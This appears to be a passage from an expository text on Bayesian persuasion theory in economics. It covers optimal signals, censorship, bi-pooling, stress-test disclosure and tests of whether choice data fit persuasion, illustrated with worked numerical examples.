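| | 0, 9, 3 | 0.75 | |

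The first split changes nothing, but it lets the sender move one case of state 1 from the first message to the second. This move lowers one action and raises the other, which yields a small net gain.

A "twist condition" ensures that such an adjustment is always available. It concerns a 3 × 3 matrix, defined for an action y and three states, with one column per state. The rows are V_y, U_y and the derivative of U_y with respect to y. If the determinant is never zero when y is the right action for some state strictly between the lowest and highest of the three, then every optimal signal pools at most two states in each message. In the linear case, neither V_y nor the derivative of U_y varies with the state, so the determinant is always zero and larger pools can also be optimal. For example, the car dealer can pool all matches above 0.2, or split that pool into equal pairs of x and 1.2 − x,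 each with mean 0.6.

Revealing nothing is therefore almost never optimal with three or more states, except for special payoffs like those of the linear case. This is true even if the sender always wants higher actions and the receiver always wants lower ones.

The single-peak assumption matters in an example from Kolotilin and colleagues, where a ruler has three castles, one of them undefended, and an enemy can attack two. With no information, the enemy finds the undefended castle with probability 2/3, but it is certain to find it if a message narrows the possibilities to two castles.

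### Whether riskier prospects lead to higher actions

The sender still has to choose which states to pair. If one message pools a low state and a high state, and another reveals a state between them, the sender must decide which message should lead to the higher action.

Suppose the receiver's action is the posterior mean, and the middle of three states currently leads to the higher of two actions. The sender can move a little probability from the two extreme states to the message that leads to the higher action, and the same amount from the middle state to the other message. If the extreme states move in proportions that average to the middle state, neither action changes, but the extreme states now lead to the higher action more often and the middle state less often. The sender gains if their benefit from the higher action over the lower one is convex in the state x, because the average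 benefit over the extremes then exceeds the benefit in the middle.

Riskier prospects should lead to higher actions if V_y is convex in x, and safer prospects should lead to higher actions if it is concave. In the example with w(x) = 1/x, V_y is 1/x, which is convex. The riskiest pair, 1/e and e, leads to the highest action, about 1.54, while the middle state, 1, is fully revealed and leads to the lowest action.

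For the weighted receiver and a sender who cares only about y, the condition is that 1/I(x) is convex. With weights 1, 1 and 3, 1/I(x) takes the values 1, 1 and 1/3, so it is concave. The improved signal in the table therefore gives the safer pair, 1/2 and 1, a higher action than the riskier pair, 0 and 1.

If riskier prospects should lead to strictly higher actions and the sender prefers pooling any two states to separating them, the optimal pairs are nested around a single disclosed state. Two differential equations determine the pairs. Other problems have more complicated solutions. In one example with states between −1 and 3, the only optimal signal sometimes reveals a negative state x and sometimes pools it with −3x.

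### Bank stress tests

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner 2018) studies a regulator who knows the quality x of a bank's asset and chooses what to tell the market. The asset will pay x plus a random shock. The bank can keep it or sell it at a price equal to the market's expectation of x. If the bank ends up with less than 1 in cash, it suffers a loss, perhaps from a run. The price depends only on the posterior mean, but the regulator's payoff also depends on x itself, because some banks need the sale more than others.

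If banks don't know their own x and the average x is below 1, the regulator should divide them into two groups. The high-score group contains every bank with x above 1 and as many weaker banks as it can hold without its average falling below 1. The regulator should choose the weaker banks with the greatest benefit relative to how far they fall short of 1.

These aren't always the strongest of the weak banks. Suppose the shock is +0.2 with probability 3/4 and −0.6 with probability 1/4. Without a sale, a bank with x = 0.8 would fall short of 1 a quarter of the time, and one with x = 0.6 would always fall short. Admitting the weaker bank costs twice as much (0.4 instead of 0.2) but prevents four times as many losses.

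If banks do know their own x, a strong bank won't sell at a price of 1. It will accept somewhat less than its asset is worth to insure against a bad shock, but stronger banks demand higher prices. The regulator then needs several groups, and should pool the weakest banks with the strongest and moderately weak banks with those just above 1. The weakest banks go in the group with the highest price because a higher price increases their shortfall by the smallest proportion. Raising the price from 1 to 1.1 increases the shortfall of a bank with x = 0.2 from 0.8 to 0.9, but doubles the shortfall of a bank with x = 0.9, from 0.1 to 0.2.

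Riskier prospects lead to higher actions here, but the example violates the fourth assumption above because the regulator does not always strictly prefer a higher price. Kolotilin and colleagues extend their analysis to this case, but they doubt that a real stress test could pool only the weakest and strongest banks. Such a test can also leave a weaker bank better off than a stronger one, which would give banks a reason to destroy assets. When Goldstein and Leitner require stronger banks to do better and forbid the regulator to randomise, the optimal groups become ordinary ranges of quality.

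### Keeping several expectations

Many of these problems still depend on only a few averages. With a payoff of w(x)y, these are the means of x and w(x). For the weighted receiver, they are the means of I(x) and I(x)x. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) analyses this approach, called moment persuasion. As in the square-root example, the quantities being averaged form a state with several dimensions, so the posterior mean is a vector. The distribution of this vector must be a mean-preserving contraction of that state's prior distribution, and a convex price function can again certify an optimum. The approach doesn't help with the quantile receiver when x can be any number in an interval, because no finite list of averages determines a quantile.

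Dworczak and Kolotilin apply their method to Rayo and Segal's model, in which each prospect has a profitability x₁ and a relevance x₂. If the receiver's opportunity cost is uniformly distributed, the probability of acceptance is proportional to expected relevance, so the sender's payoff is proportional to the product of the two posterior means. Pooling prospects (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) in equal proportions raises the average product from 0.16 to 0.25, while pooling (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) in equal proportions lowers it from 0.34 to 0.25.

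A simple identity explains the difference:

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)/2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/2)².

The sender wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum and as little as possible about the difference. Information about one is usually also information about the other, so the sender has to compromise. But if the prior is symmetric between x₁ and x₂, revealing the sum gives no information about which attribute is larger, and revealing only the sum is optimal. For a uniform prior on the unit square, Wang proves that no other distribution of posterior means is optimal. The sender's expected payoff is 7/24, or about 0.29, compared with 0.25 from either full disclosure or no disclosure.

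More generally, Dworczak and Kolotilin show that revealing ax₁ + x₂, for positive a, is optimal if and only if the resulting posterior means lie on a straight line with slope a.

### What gets harder in several dimensions

In one dimension, we can check whether a distribution of posterior means is feasible by comparing the integral of its cumulative distribution function with that of the prior at each point. There is no equally convenient test in several dimensions. We have to show that the average of every convex function is at least as high under the prior as under the distribution of posterior means, or else construct a signal that produces that distribution.

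Optimal signals can also be more complicated when the state has several dimensions. In one dimension, if the prior has a density, some optimal signal divides the states into intervals and produces at most two posterior means in each. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove a weaker result for several dimensions, which also requires a smooth payoff: some optimal signal divides the states into convex regions so that no posterior mean in a region is a weighted average of others there. This condition allows at most two posterior means per region on a line, but in a plane it allows infinitely many, such as all the points on a circle. They also construct an example where every optimal signal produces infinitely many posterior means in one region.

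Wang obtains a tighter limit by using finer regions. Some optimal distribution is always an extreme point, meaning it is not a mixture of two other feasible distributions. If the boundaries of the regions have zero prior probability, an extreme point has at most d + 1 posterior means in a region of d dimensions. There can still be uncountably many regions. For example, when the sender reveals the sum of two attributes, each possible sum is a separate line segment with its own posterior mean. If the boundaries have positive probability, the limit still holds, but a distribution that meets the condition behind it may not be an extreme point.

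Prices are also harder to construct. The solution to the pricing problem gives a price for each state, and one must extend these prices to every possible vector of posterior means. With three or more dimensions, the most natural convex extension can be discontinuous. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that a continuous convex extension exists if the slope of the reduced payoff is bounded.

### A receiver who does not use Bayes' rule

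The reduction can fail even when payoffs depend only on the mean, because the posterior means of a receiver who updates incorrectly may not average to the prior mean. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) gives the example of a "conservative" receiver, who moves only part of the way from the current belief to the Bayesian posterior.

In their example, the state is 0 or 1, the prior mean is 0.5, and the receiver is conservative, moving only halfway from their current belief to the Bayesian posterior after each message. The receiver's action equals the mean of their belief, and the sender's payoff equals the action. With a Bayesian receiver, every signal would give the sender an expected payoff of 0.5. A single message to the conservative receiver does no better. For example, if the message reveals the state, the mean of the receiver's belief becomes 0.25 or 0.75 with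 equal probability, which still averages to 0.5.

Now suppose the sender repeats the message, but only if the state is 1. The receiver's belief again moves halfway to 1, from 0.75 to 0.875. The final beliefs are 0.25 and 0.875, with an average of 9/16. No distribution with this average is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The sender gains because, after the first message, the sender knows that the state is 1 and that further evidence will raise the receiver's belief, while the receiver still thinks the state might be 0.

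Repeating the message indefinitely when the state is 1 brings the sender's payoff close to 0.625. Azrieli and Das find a strategy that approaches 0.635 by starting with a less informative signal, which always sends good news in state 1 and sends it about 41.5 per cent of the time in state 0. After good news, the sender reveals the state, and keeps repeating the message if it is 1. If it is 0, the receiver's belief falls from a higher starting point and ends at about 0.30 instead of 0.25. No strategy can earn more than 0.75, because the receiver's average belief when the state is 0 cannot exceed the prior of 0.5. The best possible payoff is unknown even in this simple example.

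Concavification still works for a biased receiver who gets only one message, because each Bayesian posterior leads to a single biased posterior. If the receiver gets several messages, the order of the same evidence can change their final belief, so the Bayesian posterior no longer determines the action.

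## How the reduced problem is solved

When the reduction holds, the sender looks for the feasible distribution of posterior means that gives the highest average of φ(z). G denotes its cumulative distribution function.

### Which distributions a signal can produce

Each message replaces the states behind it with their average, so posterior means are never more spread out than the states themselves. To measure the difference, pick a threshold c and ask how far, on average, a random draw falls short of it, counting draws above c as zero. This average shortfall equals the area under the cumulative distribution from 0 to c. The slack function compares the shortfall under the prior with the shortfall under G:

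I(z) = ∫₀ᶻ [F0(t) − G(t)] dt.

The slack is never negative. A message that leads to a posterior mean above c adds no shortfall to G, though some of the states that produce it may lie below c. If the posterior mean is below c, the average shortfall of the states that produce the message is at least as large as the shortfall of their mean. At z = 1, every draw contributes its full distance below 1, so I(1) = 0 means only that G and the prior have the same mean.

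A receiver with an outside option worth c gets the larger of z and c. The slack I(c) is how much more this receiver would expect to get if the sender revealed the state.

A distribution that satisfies both conditions is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. By Strassen's theorem, for each such distribution there is a signal that produces it, so these are exactly the feasible distributions.

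The prior is uniform on [0, 1] in this and the later numerical examples unless stated otherwise. If the sender wants two equally likely posterior means, the slack on the interval between them is lowest at 0.5.

| Posterior means | I(0.5) | Feasible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.025 | No |

To get posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3, the sender can send one message when the state is between 1/12 and 7/12, and another when it is outside that range. To get 1/4 and 3/4, the sender has to reveal which half of the interval contains the state. No signal can produce two equally likely means that are further apart.

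If I(c) = 0 at a point c strictly between 0 and 1, as in the second row, no message mixes states below c with states above it. The shortfall at such a message's mean would be strictly smaller than the average shortfall of its states, and no other message could make up the difference. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, uses this argument to split a persuasion problem into separate problems on either side of c. If the slack is zero throughout an interval, the sender reveals every state in it.

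### Why concavifying φ can give an impossible answer

In the car dealer's problem with a threshold of 0.7, the receiver accepts when z ≥ 0.7, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 otherwise. The concave closure is again higher than the payoff the sender can achieve. To reach it, the sender would need a posterior mean of 0.7 with probability 5/7 and of 0 with probability 2/7.

This fails between z = 0 and z = 4/7, where the slack function is negative. G jumps to 2/7 at z = 0, while the prior's cumulative distribution starts from zero and rises gradually.

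A feasible alternative is to reveal states below 0.4 and pool the rest. The pool has mean 0.7 and probability 0.6, so the receiver accepts 60 per cent of the time. Comparing this signal with every other feasible one is impractical, but a price function can show that none does better.

### A price function as proof

Dworczak and Martini proved that a feasible distribution G is optimal if there is a function Λ with the following properties:

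- Λ is convex.
- Λ(z) is at least φ(z) for every z.
- Λ(z) equals φ(z) at every posterior mean that occurs under G.
- Λ is affine on every interval where I(z) > 0.

The proof is short. Let H be any feasible distribution. Since Λ is never below φ, the average of φ under H is at most the average of Λ under H. Since Λ is convex and H is less spread out than the prior, this is in turn at most the average of Λ under the prior:

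E_H[φ] ≤ E_H[Λ] ≤ E_F0[Λ].

The last number does not depend on H, so it limits what any signal can earn. G reaches the limit if both inequalities hold with equality. The first does because Λ touches φ wherever G puts a posterior mean. For the second, integrate by parts twice. If Λ is smooth, the gap between its averages under the prior and under G is

∫₀¹ Λ″(z)I(z) dz.

Both factors are nonnegative, so the gap is zero only if Λ has no curvature where the slack is positive. This also rules out kinks there, because a kink counts as curvature concentrated at one point.

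In place of the last condition, *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) requires Λ to have the same average under G as under the prior. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) requires Λ to be affine on any interval whose states the signal pools. These requirements are equivalent given the other conditions.

For the receiver with a threshold of 0.7, let

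Λ(z) = 0 for z up to 0.4, and Λ(z) = (z − 0.4)/0.3 above that.

Λ is convex and never below φ. It equals φ at the revealed states, where both are 0, and at the pooled mean of 0.7, where both are 1. The slack is zero up to 0.4 and positive between 0.4 and 1, so Λ's only kink, at 0.4, is allowed. The average of Λ under the prior is the area of a triangle with base 0.6 and height 2, which is 0.6. So no signal can make the receiver accept more than 60 per cent of the time.

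Λ is easy to find once one has guessed the signal. It must equal φ where the sender reveals the state and be a straight line over the pool. That line starts at 0 when z = 0.4 and passes through 1 when z = 0.7.

None of the four conditions is redundant. In each row of the next table, Λ violates one condition and satisfies the other three, and one could use it to "prove" that a signal worse than censorship is optimal.

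| Violated condition | Λ | Signal it would endorse | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex | φ itself | Reveal everything | 30% |
| Never below φ | 0 everywhere | Reveal nothing | 0% |
| Touches φ at posterior means | 1 everywhere | Reveal nothing | 0% |
| Affine where slack is positive | 0 up to 0.5, then (z − 0.5)/0.2 | Reveal nothing | 0% |

The function in the last row still gives a valid upper bound on acceptance, of 62.5 per cent, but no signal reaches it.

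### What the prices measure

Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the prices by imagining a wholesaler who wants to buy all the sender's states for as little as possible. The sender can instead earn income by bundling states into messages, so the wholesaler must set prices at which no bundle earns more than its states would sell for. At the best prices for the wholesaler, every bundle the sender would make earns exactly what its states would sell for.

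In the example, a state of 1 has a price of 2, although each acceptance is worth at most 1. At the margin, each extra unit of this state lets the sender add a unit of states near 0.4 to the pool without lowering its mean below 0.7, which produces two more acceptances. A state of 0.5 has a price of only 1/3. Adding a unit of it to the pool produces one acceptance but lowers the mean, so the sender must remove two-thirds of a unit of states near 0.4 to bring the mean back to 0.7.

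The wholesaler image also explains why prices are convex. Because only the mean matters, equal amounts of states 0 and 1 can replace the same total amount of state 0.5. If the price of 0.5 exceeded the average price of 0 and 1, the sender could mix states 0 and 1 and sell the mixture as 0.5. The wholesaler prevents this by offering convex prices.

A price function Λ remains convex and never below φ when the prior changes, so its average under any prior on [0, 1] is an upper bound on the sender's payoff for that prior. For the example's Λ, the bound is exact whenever the states above 0.4 average 0.7. A proof in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) reuses a price function in a similar way. It changes the prior but keeps the slack at zero wherever it was zero before, so the old price function is still affine wherever the new slack is positive.

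If φ is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, then a distribution is optimal if and only if some price function certifies it. Step functions are not Lipschitz, but Arieli and colleagues report a weaker condition, due to Dizdar and Kováč, that covers most of them. Under this condition, φ need only be bounded, take the higher value at any jump, and be Lipschitz near 0 and near 1. The step at 0.7 qualifies if the receiver accepts when indifferent. If the sender has several optimal distributions, one price function certifies them all, since each must give the sender an expected payoff equal to the average of Λ under the prior.

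The theorem checks a guess but does not supply one. To make good guesses, it helps to know what optimal signals can look like.

### Revealing low states and pooling high ones

The signal in the 0.7 example is *upper censorship*, in which the sender reveals states below a cutoff and pools those above it. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin and colleagues prove that upper censorship is optimal for every prior if and only if the sender's marginal utility φ′ is quasi-concave, meaning that it never rises after it starts to fall. The reduced payoff is then S-shaped, convex at first and concave afterwards. The theorem assumes that φ is twice continuously differentiable and that the prior has a positive density. Full disclosure and no disclosure count as censorship with cutoffs of 1 and 0.

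This signal suits an S-shaped φ because the sender gains from separating states where φ is convex and pooling states where it is concave. The cutoff lies below the inflection point because the sender also gains by adding some states from the convex part to the pool.

To find the cutoff c, let m be the mean of the pool and f0 the density of the prior. A small increase in c has two effects. The states that leave the pool now earn φ(c) each, where they used to earn φ(m). Their departure also raises the mean of the remaining pool, and the sender gains φ′(m) per unit of that increase on every state still in it. Altogether, the sender's payoff changes at the rate

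f0(c)[φ(c) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(c − m)].

At an interior optimum this is zero, so the tangent to φ at m meets the graph of φ again at c. The price function follows φ up to c and the tangent from there on. Kolotilin and colleagues interpret the price function as the payoff of an imaginary third party. This payoff is convex, so the third party prefers full disclosure, which gives it exactly what censorship gives the sender. The sender's payoff is never higher than the third party's, so the sender cannot improve on censorship.

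Suppose, for example, that the receiver's outside option has density 6t(1 − t), which peaks at 0.5. The reduced payoff is then φ(z) = 3z² − 2z³, and the tangent to this curve at m meets it again at c = 1.5 − 2m. Under a uniform prior, the mean of the states above c is m = (1 + c)/2, so c = 1/4 and m = 5/8. The receiver then accepts with probability 0.526, compared with 0.5 under either full or no disclosure.

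The converse, that φ must be S-shaped, requires upper censorship to be optimal for every prior. If φ is not S-shaped, φ′ falls before it rises on some interval of states. If the prior puts almost all its weight on that interval, it is better to pool low states and reveal high ones. Upper censorship could still be optimal for the same φ under another prior. An economist who knows the prior therefore doesn't need φ to be S-shaped, unless the conclusion must also hold for every other prior.

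When the sender cares only about the probability of acceptance, φ is the cumulative distribution function of the receiver's outside option, so it is S-shaped exactly when its density has a single peak. A single peak may not be enough when the sender also puts weight ρ on the receiver's gain. The reduced payoff is S-shaped for every ρ if and only if the density is log-concave, a stronger condition that the normal and many other standard distributions satisfy.

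Kolotilin and colleagues also show that the cutoff falls, so the sender reveals less, when the sender becomes more risk averse or when φ shifts left because receivers have become easier to persuade. In the step example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.2. If φ comes from a log-concave density, the sender also reveals less when the weight on the receiver's gain falls.

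### Splitting an interval into two means

Upper censorship uses at most one pool. For other payoffs, an optimal signal can require several pools, and sometimes two different posterior means from the same interval of states. Arieli and colleagues call a distribution *bi-pooling* if it divides the states into intervals, or single revealed states, with at most two posterior means in each. As noted earlier, some bi-pooling distribution is always optimal if the prior has a density. Arieli and colleagues assume only that no single state has positive probability.

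Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack independently proved a parallel result in 2021. The idea is that three means in one interval are never necessary. Suppose the slack is positive throughout the interval and G has three means there. The sender can move a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, keeping the average constant, or do the reverse. If the change is small enough, the slack stays positive and both new distributions are feasible. G is halfway between them and the sender's payoff is linear in the distribution, so the two changes have equal and opposite effects on the payoff, and at least one of them does not lower it.

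Take the interval from 0.1 to 0.6, with states uniformly distributed inside it, and suppose the sender wants posterior means of 0.2 and 0.4. The interval's mean is 0.35, so their weights must be 1/4 and 3/4. There are several ways to produce them:

- **With randomisation:** when the state is below 0.3, send the low message with probability 5/8. In all other cases, send the high message.
- **Without randomisation:** send the low message when the state is between 0.1375 and 0.2625, and the high message elsewhere in the interval.

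The deterministic signal is nested, meaning that the states that lead to one message are surrounded by those that lead to the other. Arieli and colleagues prove that nested intervals can implement every bi-pooling distribution.

Not every pair of means is feasible. Means of 0.2 and 0.5 would need equal weights, but the largest group of states with mean 0.2 runs from 0.1 to 0.3, which is only 40 per cent of the interval. For uniformly distributed states, a pair is feasible if and only if the two means lie on either side of the interval's mean and are at most half the interval's length apart. Here the limit is 0.25, so 0.2 and 0.4 are feasible.

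A single mean per interval is not always enough. Let

φ(z) = −(1 − 36(z − 0.5)²)².

This is 0 at 1/3 and 2/3 and negative everywhere else, so the sender wants only those two means. As shown earlier, a signal can produce them under the uniform prior, but not by dividing the states into two intervals. An interval that starts at 0 and has mean 1/3 must end at 2/3, which leaves the states above 2/3 with a mean of 5/6. The price function is Λ = 0, a horizontal line that touches φ at both peaks. Concavification gives the right answer here because the peaks are only 1/3 apart. If they were 0.6 apart, it would give a pair of means that no signal can produce.

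Arieli and colleagues also prove that every bi-pooling distribution is the unique optimum for some continuous φ, so no smaller class suffices for every continuous φ.

This result narrows the search for a price function Λ. If φ has finitely many convex and concave pieces, Λ consists of three kinds of segments. Where the sender reveals the state, Λ equals φ, which must be convex there. Over a pool, Λ is a line tangent to φ at the pool's mean, and over an interval with two means, it is a line tangent to φ at both.

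Lines that touch φ twice are rare, so Arieli and colleagues suggest starting with them. They illustrate this with a payoff that has seven alternating convex and concave pieces. It has three such lines, but two fail the feasibility test because their tangent points are too far apart. The remaining line leads to the solution, which produces two posterior means from the lowest states, pools the next group into one, and fully discloses the highest states.

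### When the signal must be monotone

A nested signal may be hard to use in practice, because a bank or student who scored worse than a weaker rival would have reason to complain. In the deterministic example above, states just above 0.1 lead to a posterior mean of 0.4, while higher states near 0.2 lead to a mean of 0.2.

Randomisation can remove this reversal. Arieli and colleagues show that there is always an optimal signal that gives higher states a better lottery over posterior means, as in the randomised version of the example. But a bank regulator may be unable to run a credible lottery. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, in *On Monotone Persuasion*, therefore require signals to be deterministic and monotone, so that each message reveals either a single state or an interval of states.

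This often doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Dworczak and Martini found a condition on φ under which a signal of this kind is optimal when the state is continuous. The condition holds if φ has no M-shaped region, where it is concave, then convex, then concave again.

For the M-shaped payoff with peaks at 1/3 and 2/3, the restriction makes the sender worse off. Without it, the sender gets 0 by revealing the right information. Revealing nothing gives −1, and revealing whether the state is above 0.5 gives about −1.56, because the resulting means, 1/4 and 3/4, lie outside the peaks. No other cutoff gives more than −1, so under the restriction the sender does best to reveal nothing.

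Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk show that for M-shaped payoffs and a continuous state, the optimal monotone signal reveals at most a middle range of states and pools the states on each side. If the best unrestricted signal must have a nested structure, the middle range disappears, and the sender uses a single cutoff or reveals nothing. In the earlier media example, if society is polarised, with two peaks in citizens' thresholds, the government then bans every outlet or allows just one moderate outlet.

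The restriction to monotone signals can also matter for an S-shaped payoff if there are only finitely many states. The best unrestricted signal is then upper censorship, but the sender may have to randomise at the cutoff state. The optimal monotone signal has the same cutoff state and either always reveals it or always pools it.

The courtroom example has this structure, except that the prosecutor's payoff is a step function instead of a smooth S-shaped curve. If the prosecutor cannot randomise when the defendant is innocent, the investigation can only reveal whether the defendant is guilty or reveal nothing, so at most 30 in 100 defendants are convicted, instead of 60.

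A deterministic signal can sometimes avoid this loss by giving up monotonicity. Suppose 40 of the 70 innocent defendants were very slightly culpable and the other 30 entirely blameless. An investigation could pool the 30 blameless defendants with the 30 guilty ones and identify the other 40. The judge would again convict 60 defendants, including all the blameless ones, and acquit the 40 who were slightly culpable.

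### Minimum and maximum disclosure

The law may require a sender to reveal a minimum amount of information, and cost or privacy may limit how much the sender can reveal. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* represents each limit as a distribution of posterior means. The sender's distribution must be at least as spread out as the first and no more spread out than the second. More information means less slack, so the slack I(z) must lie between two given curves. Without these limits, the lower curve is zero and the upper curve is the slack from revealing nothing.

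For an S-shaped payoff, a stricter minimum disclosure requirement makes the sender fully reveal a larger range of low states, even if the new requirement concerns only high ones. With φ(z) = 3z² − 2z³, the unrestricted sender reveals states below 0.25. If the sender must at least disclose whether the state is above 0.75, states above 0.75 can no longer be pooled with lower ones to raise the pool's mean. The same tangent condition, applied to states below 0.75, then gives a cutoff of 0.375. The sender now reveals states below 0.375, pools those between 0.375 and 0.75, and pools those above 0.75 separately.

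### A receiver who already knows something

The same two limits apply when the receiver has some information before the sender acts. Further messages cannot make the receiver less informed than before, and they cannot reveal more than the state. Sorokin shows that these limits usually allow outcomes the sender cannot achieve. If the state has a positive density, they describe exactly what the sender can achieve only when the receiver's initial information divides the states into intervals and reveals which one contains the state.

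The problem can be solved separately on each interval because the initial information leaves no slack at the boundaries, so no message that satisfies both limits can mix states from different intervals. Within an interval, the receiver knows only the prior, and the ordinary feasibility condition applies.

With overlapping information, a distribution of posterior means can satisfy both limits even though no signal can produce it. In Sorokin's example, the receiver sees L if the state is below 0.4, H if it is above 0.6, and either one with equal probability in between. The posterior means are 0.26 after L and 0.74 after H. The sender wants final means of 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability. This distribution satisfies both limits because it is more spread out than the initial one, and revealing which half contains the state would produce it for an uninformed receiver.

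But a receiver who has seen L knows that the state is at most 0.6, so no further message can raise the mean to 0.75. The final mean would then always be 0.25, but the final means after L must average 0.26. Distributions close enough to an impossible one are also impossible, so the failure extends beyond a few special targets.

The problem arises with many realistic kinds of information. For example, a receiver who has observed the state with normally distributed noise never satisfies the interval condition. A law avoids the problem if it sets only a minimum level of informativeness, because the sender can then design the whole disclosure at once and reach any distribution between the limits. The problem can arise when the law prescribes a particular noisy test, since the test result is then something the receiver already knows.

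A sender who can observe the receiver's initial information and wants to maximise the average of a fixed φ can avoid this difficulty by solving a separate problem for each thing the receiver might have learned, using the receiver's belief at that point as the prior. A price function can certify each solution. Using only the two limits and ignoring the receiver's exact beliefs gives an upper bound on the payoff. The bound is exact if some signal can produce the distribution that attains it.

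Separate solutions are not enough in an auction, because revenue depends on how bids from across the whole distribution compare. Sorokin solves the interval case for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With three initially uninformed bidders, the seller should let each learn their exact valuation if it is in the lowest quarter of the distribution, and pool all higher valuations. If bidders already know whether their valuations are in the top quarter, the seller should reveal valuations in the lowest three-eighths, pool those in the next three-eighths, and tell bidders in the top quarter nothing more.

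## Testing choice data for persuasion through the expected state

Jeffrey Mensch's *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* provides a test of whether persuasion could explain a receiver's choices. The analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, but not what the sender wants. The analyst also has state-dependent choice data, which show how often the receiver chooses each action from each menu in each state.

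When the sender is hidden, persuasion is one possible explanation for choices that otherwise look random. If the sender is known, such as a firm that publishes ratings for its own reasons, the test shows whether any objective would make its signal optimal.

### Reading beliefs off choices

An action's *revealed posterior* is the distribution of states across the times the receiver chose it. In the courtroom example, the judge convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so the revealed posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 for conviction and 0 for acquittal.

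The receiver may have held several different beliefs when choosing the same action, and the revealed posterior is only their average. This is harmless here because the sender's payoff depends only on how often each action occurs in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that any signal can be replaced, without lowering the sender's payoff, by one that recommends an action the receiver then takes.

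The first condition, *No Improving Action Switches* (NIAS), concerns only the receiver. It requires that she could not do better by replacing one action with another every time she chose it, which means that each action is optimal at its revealed posterior. Caplin and Martin (2015) showed in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* that this is the only observable implication of being a Bayesian who maximises expected utility. If the judge had convicted 20 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, she would have done better to acquit all 60, and no information from any source could explain her verdicts.

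### Why the sender must strictly gain

NIAS does not identify the source of the receiver's information. If the sender can have any preferences, NIAS is the only restriction on the data, because a sender who is indifferent between all actions finds every signal optimal.

Mensch therefore assumes that the sender informs the receiver only if this is strictly better than silence. Ties between informing and silence are knife-edge cases, but they can arise for ordinary preferences when the prior changes. Suppose the receiver chooses a if the probability of the second of two states is at most 1/3, c if it is at least 2/3, and b in between, and the sender gets 1 from a or c and 0 from b. At a prior of 0.5, full disclosure raises the sender's payoff from 0 to 1. At a prior of 0.2, the receiver chooses a even without information, so full disclosure is still optimal but gains the sender nothing, and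 under Mensch's assumption the sender stays silent.

### A signal that suits no sender

With the strict-gain assumption, even one menu can rule out every possible sender. In Mensch's first example there are two equally likely states, and p is the probability of the second. The receiver's expected payoffs from four actions are

- a: 1 − p
- b: 0.9 − 0.5p
- c: 0.6
- d: 2p − 1.

Action a is best up to p = 0.2, b from 0.2 to 0.6, c from 0.6 to 0.8, and d above that. In the data, the receiver chooses b at a revealed posterior of 0.4 and c at 0.8. Each action is optimal at its revealed posterior, so NIAS holds. The posteriors average to the prior of 0.5 if b has probability 3/4 and c has probability 1/4.

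The sender can replace the message that leads to 0.4 with two messages, one that leads to 0.2 with probability 1/3 and one that leads to 0.5 with probability 2/3. The average is still 0.4, and b is optimal at both new posteriors. The receiver therefore chooses b as often as before in each state, and the sender's payoff is the same, whatever the sender wants.

But half of all messages now leave the receiver at the prior. The sender could do better by using the original signal in those cases, since by assumption it gives a higher payoff than no information. The new signal is therefore not optimal, and neither is the original, which gives the sender the same expected payoff.

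Mensch draws the example for a sender who gets 1.2 − 2p from b and 2p − 0.8 from c. Sending no signal gives this sender 0.2, and the observed signal gives 0.5. Splitting the message that leads to 0.4 still gives 0.5, but repeating the original signal when the belief returns to the prior raises this to 0.65. The best signal leads to beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability and gives the sender 0.8.

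With a single menu, data that satisfy NIAS can fail only in this way. Mensch proves that an informative signal is inconsistent with persuasion exactly when the receiver chooses some action that would also be optimal at the prior and would remain optimal if its revealed posterior moved a little further from the prior. In the example, b is optimal at the prior of 0.5 and would remain optimal if its revealed posterior moved from 0.4 towards 0.2.

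The courtroom record passes the test because the judge would acquit without information and acquitted defendants are certainly innocent. Their posterior is 0, which cannot move further from the prior of 0.3. If a tenth of the acquitted defendants were guilty, and the judge still convicted some others, the record would fail for every possible prosecutor, because one could split the posterior of 0.1 into 0 and 0.3 without changing any verdict.

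The test places no such restriction on the convicted defendants. Any revealed posterior from 0.5 to 1 would pass, because a sender with suitable preferences might want exactly that mix of guilty and innocent people convicted. Data from a single menu therefore provide a fairly weak test.

### Combining menus

Several menus together give a stronger test, because the same sender has to explain all of them. In another of Mensch's examples the two states are again equally likely, and the receiver gets 2 − 3p from a, 1 from b and 3p − 1 from c. She prefers a to b when p is below 1/3 and c to b when p is above 2/3. The data cover three menus:

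- from a, b and c, she chooses a at 1/3 and c at 2/3
- from a and b, she chooses a at 0 and b at 1
- from b and c, she chooses b at 0 and c at 1.

Each menu passes the test on its own, but the menus fail it together. We can show this by changing the beliefs behind 16 of the recorded decisions as follows.

| Menu | Action | Decisions | Posterior before | Posterior after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
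| a, b, c | a | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| | c | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| a, b | a | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| | b | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b, c | b | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | c | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The receiver is still willing to choose each action at that action's new posterior. Within each menu, the posteriors have the same average as before, so the new signals are feasible. Across the three menus, each action occurs as often in each state as it did before. For instance, the four decisions for b were split evenly between p = 1 and p = 0, and now all occur at 1/2.

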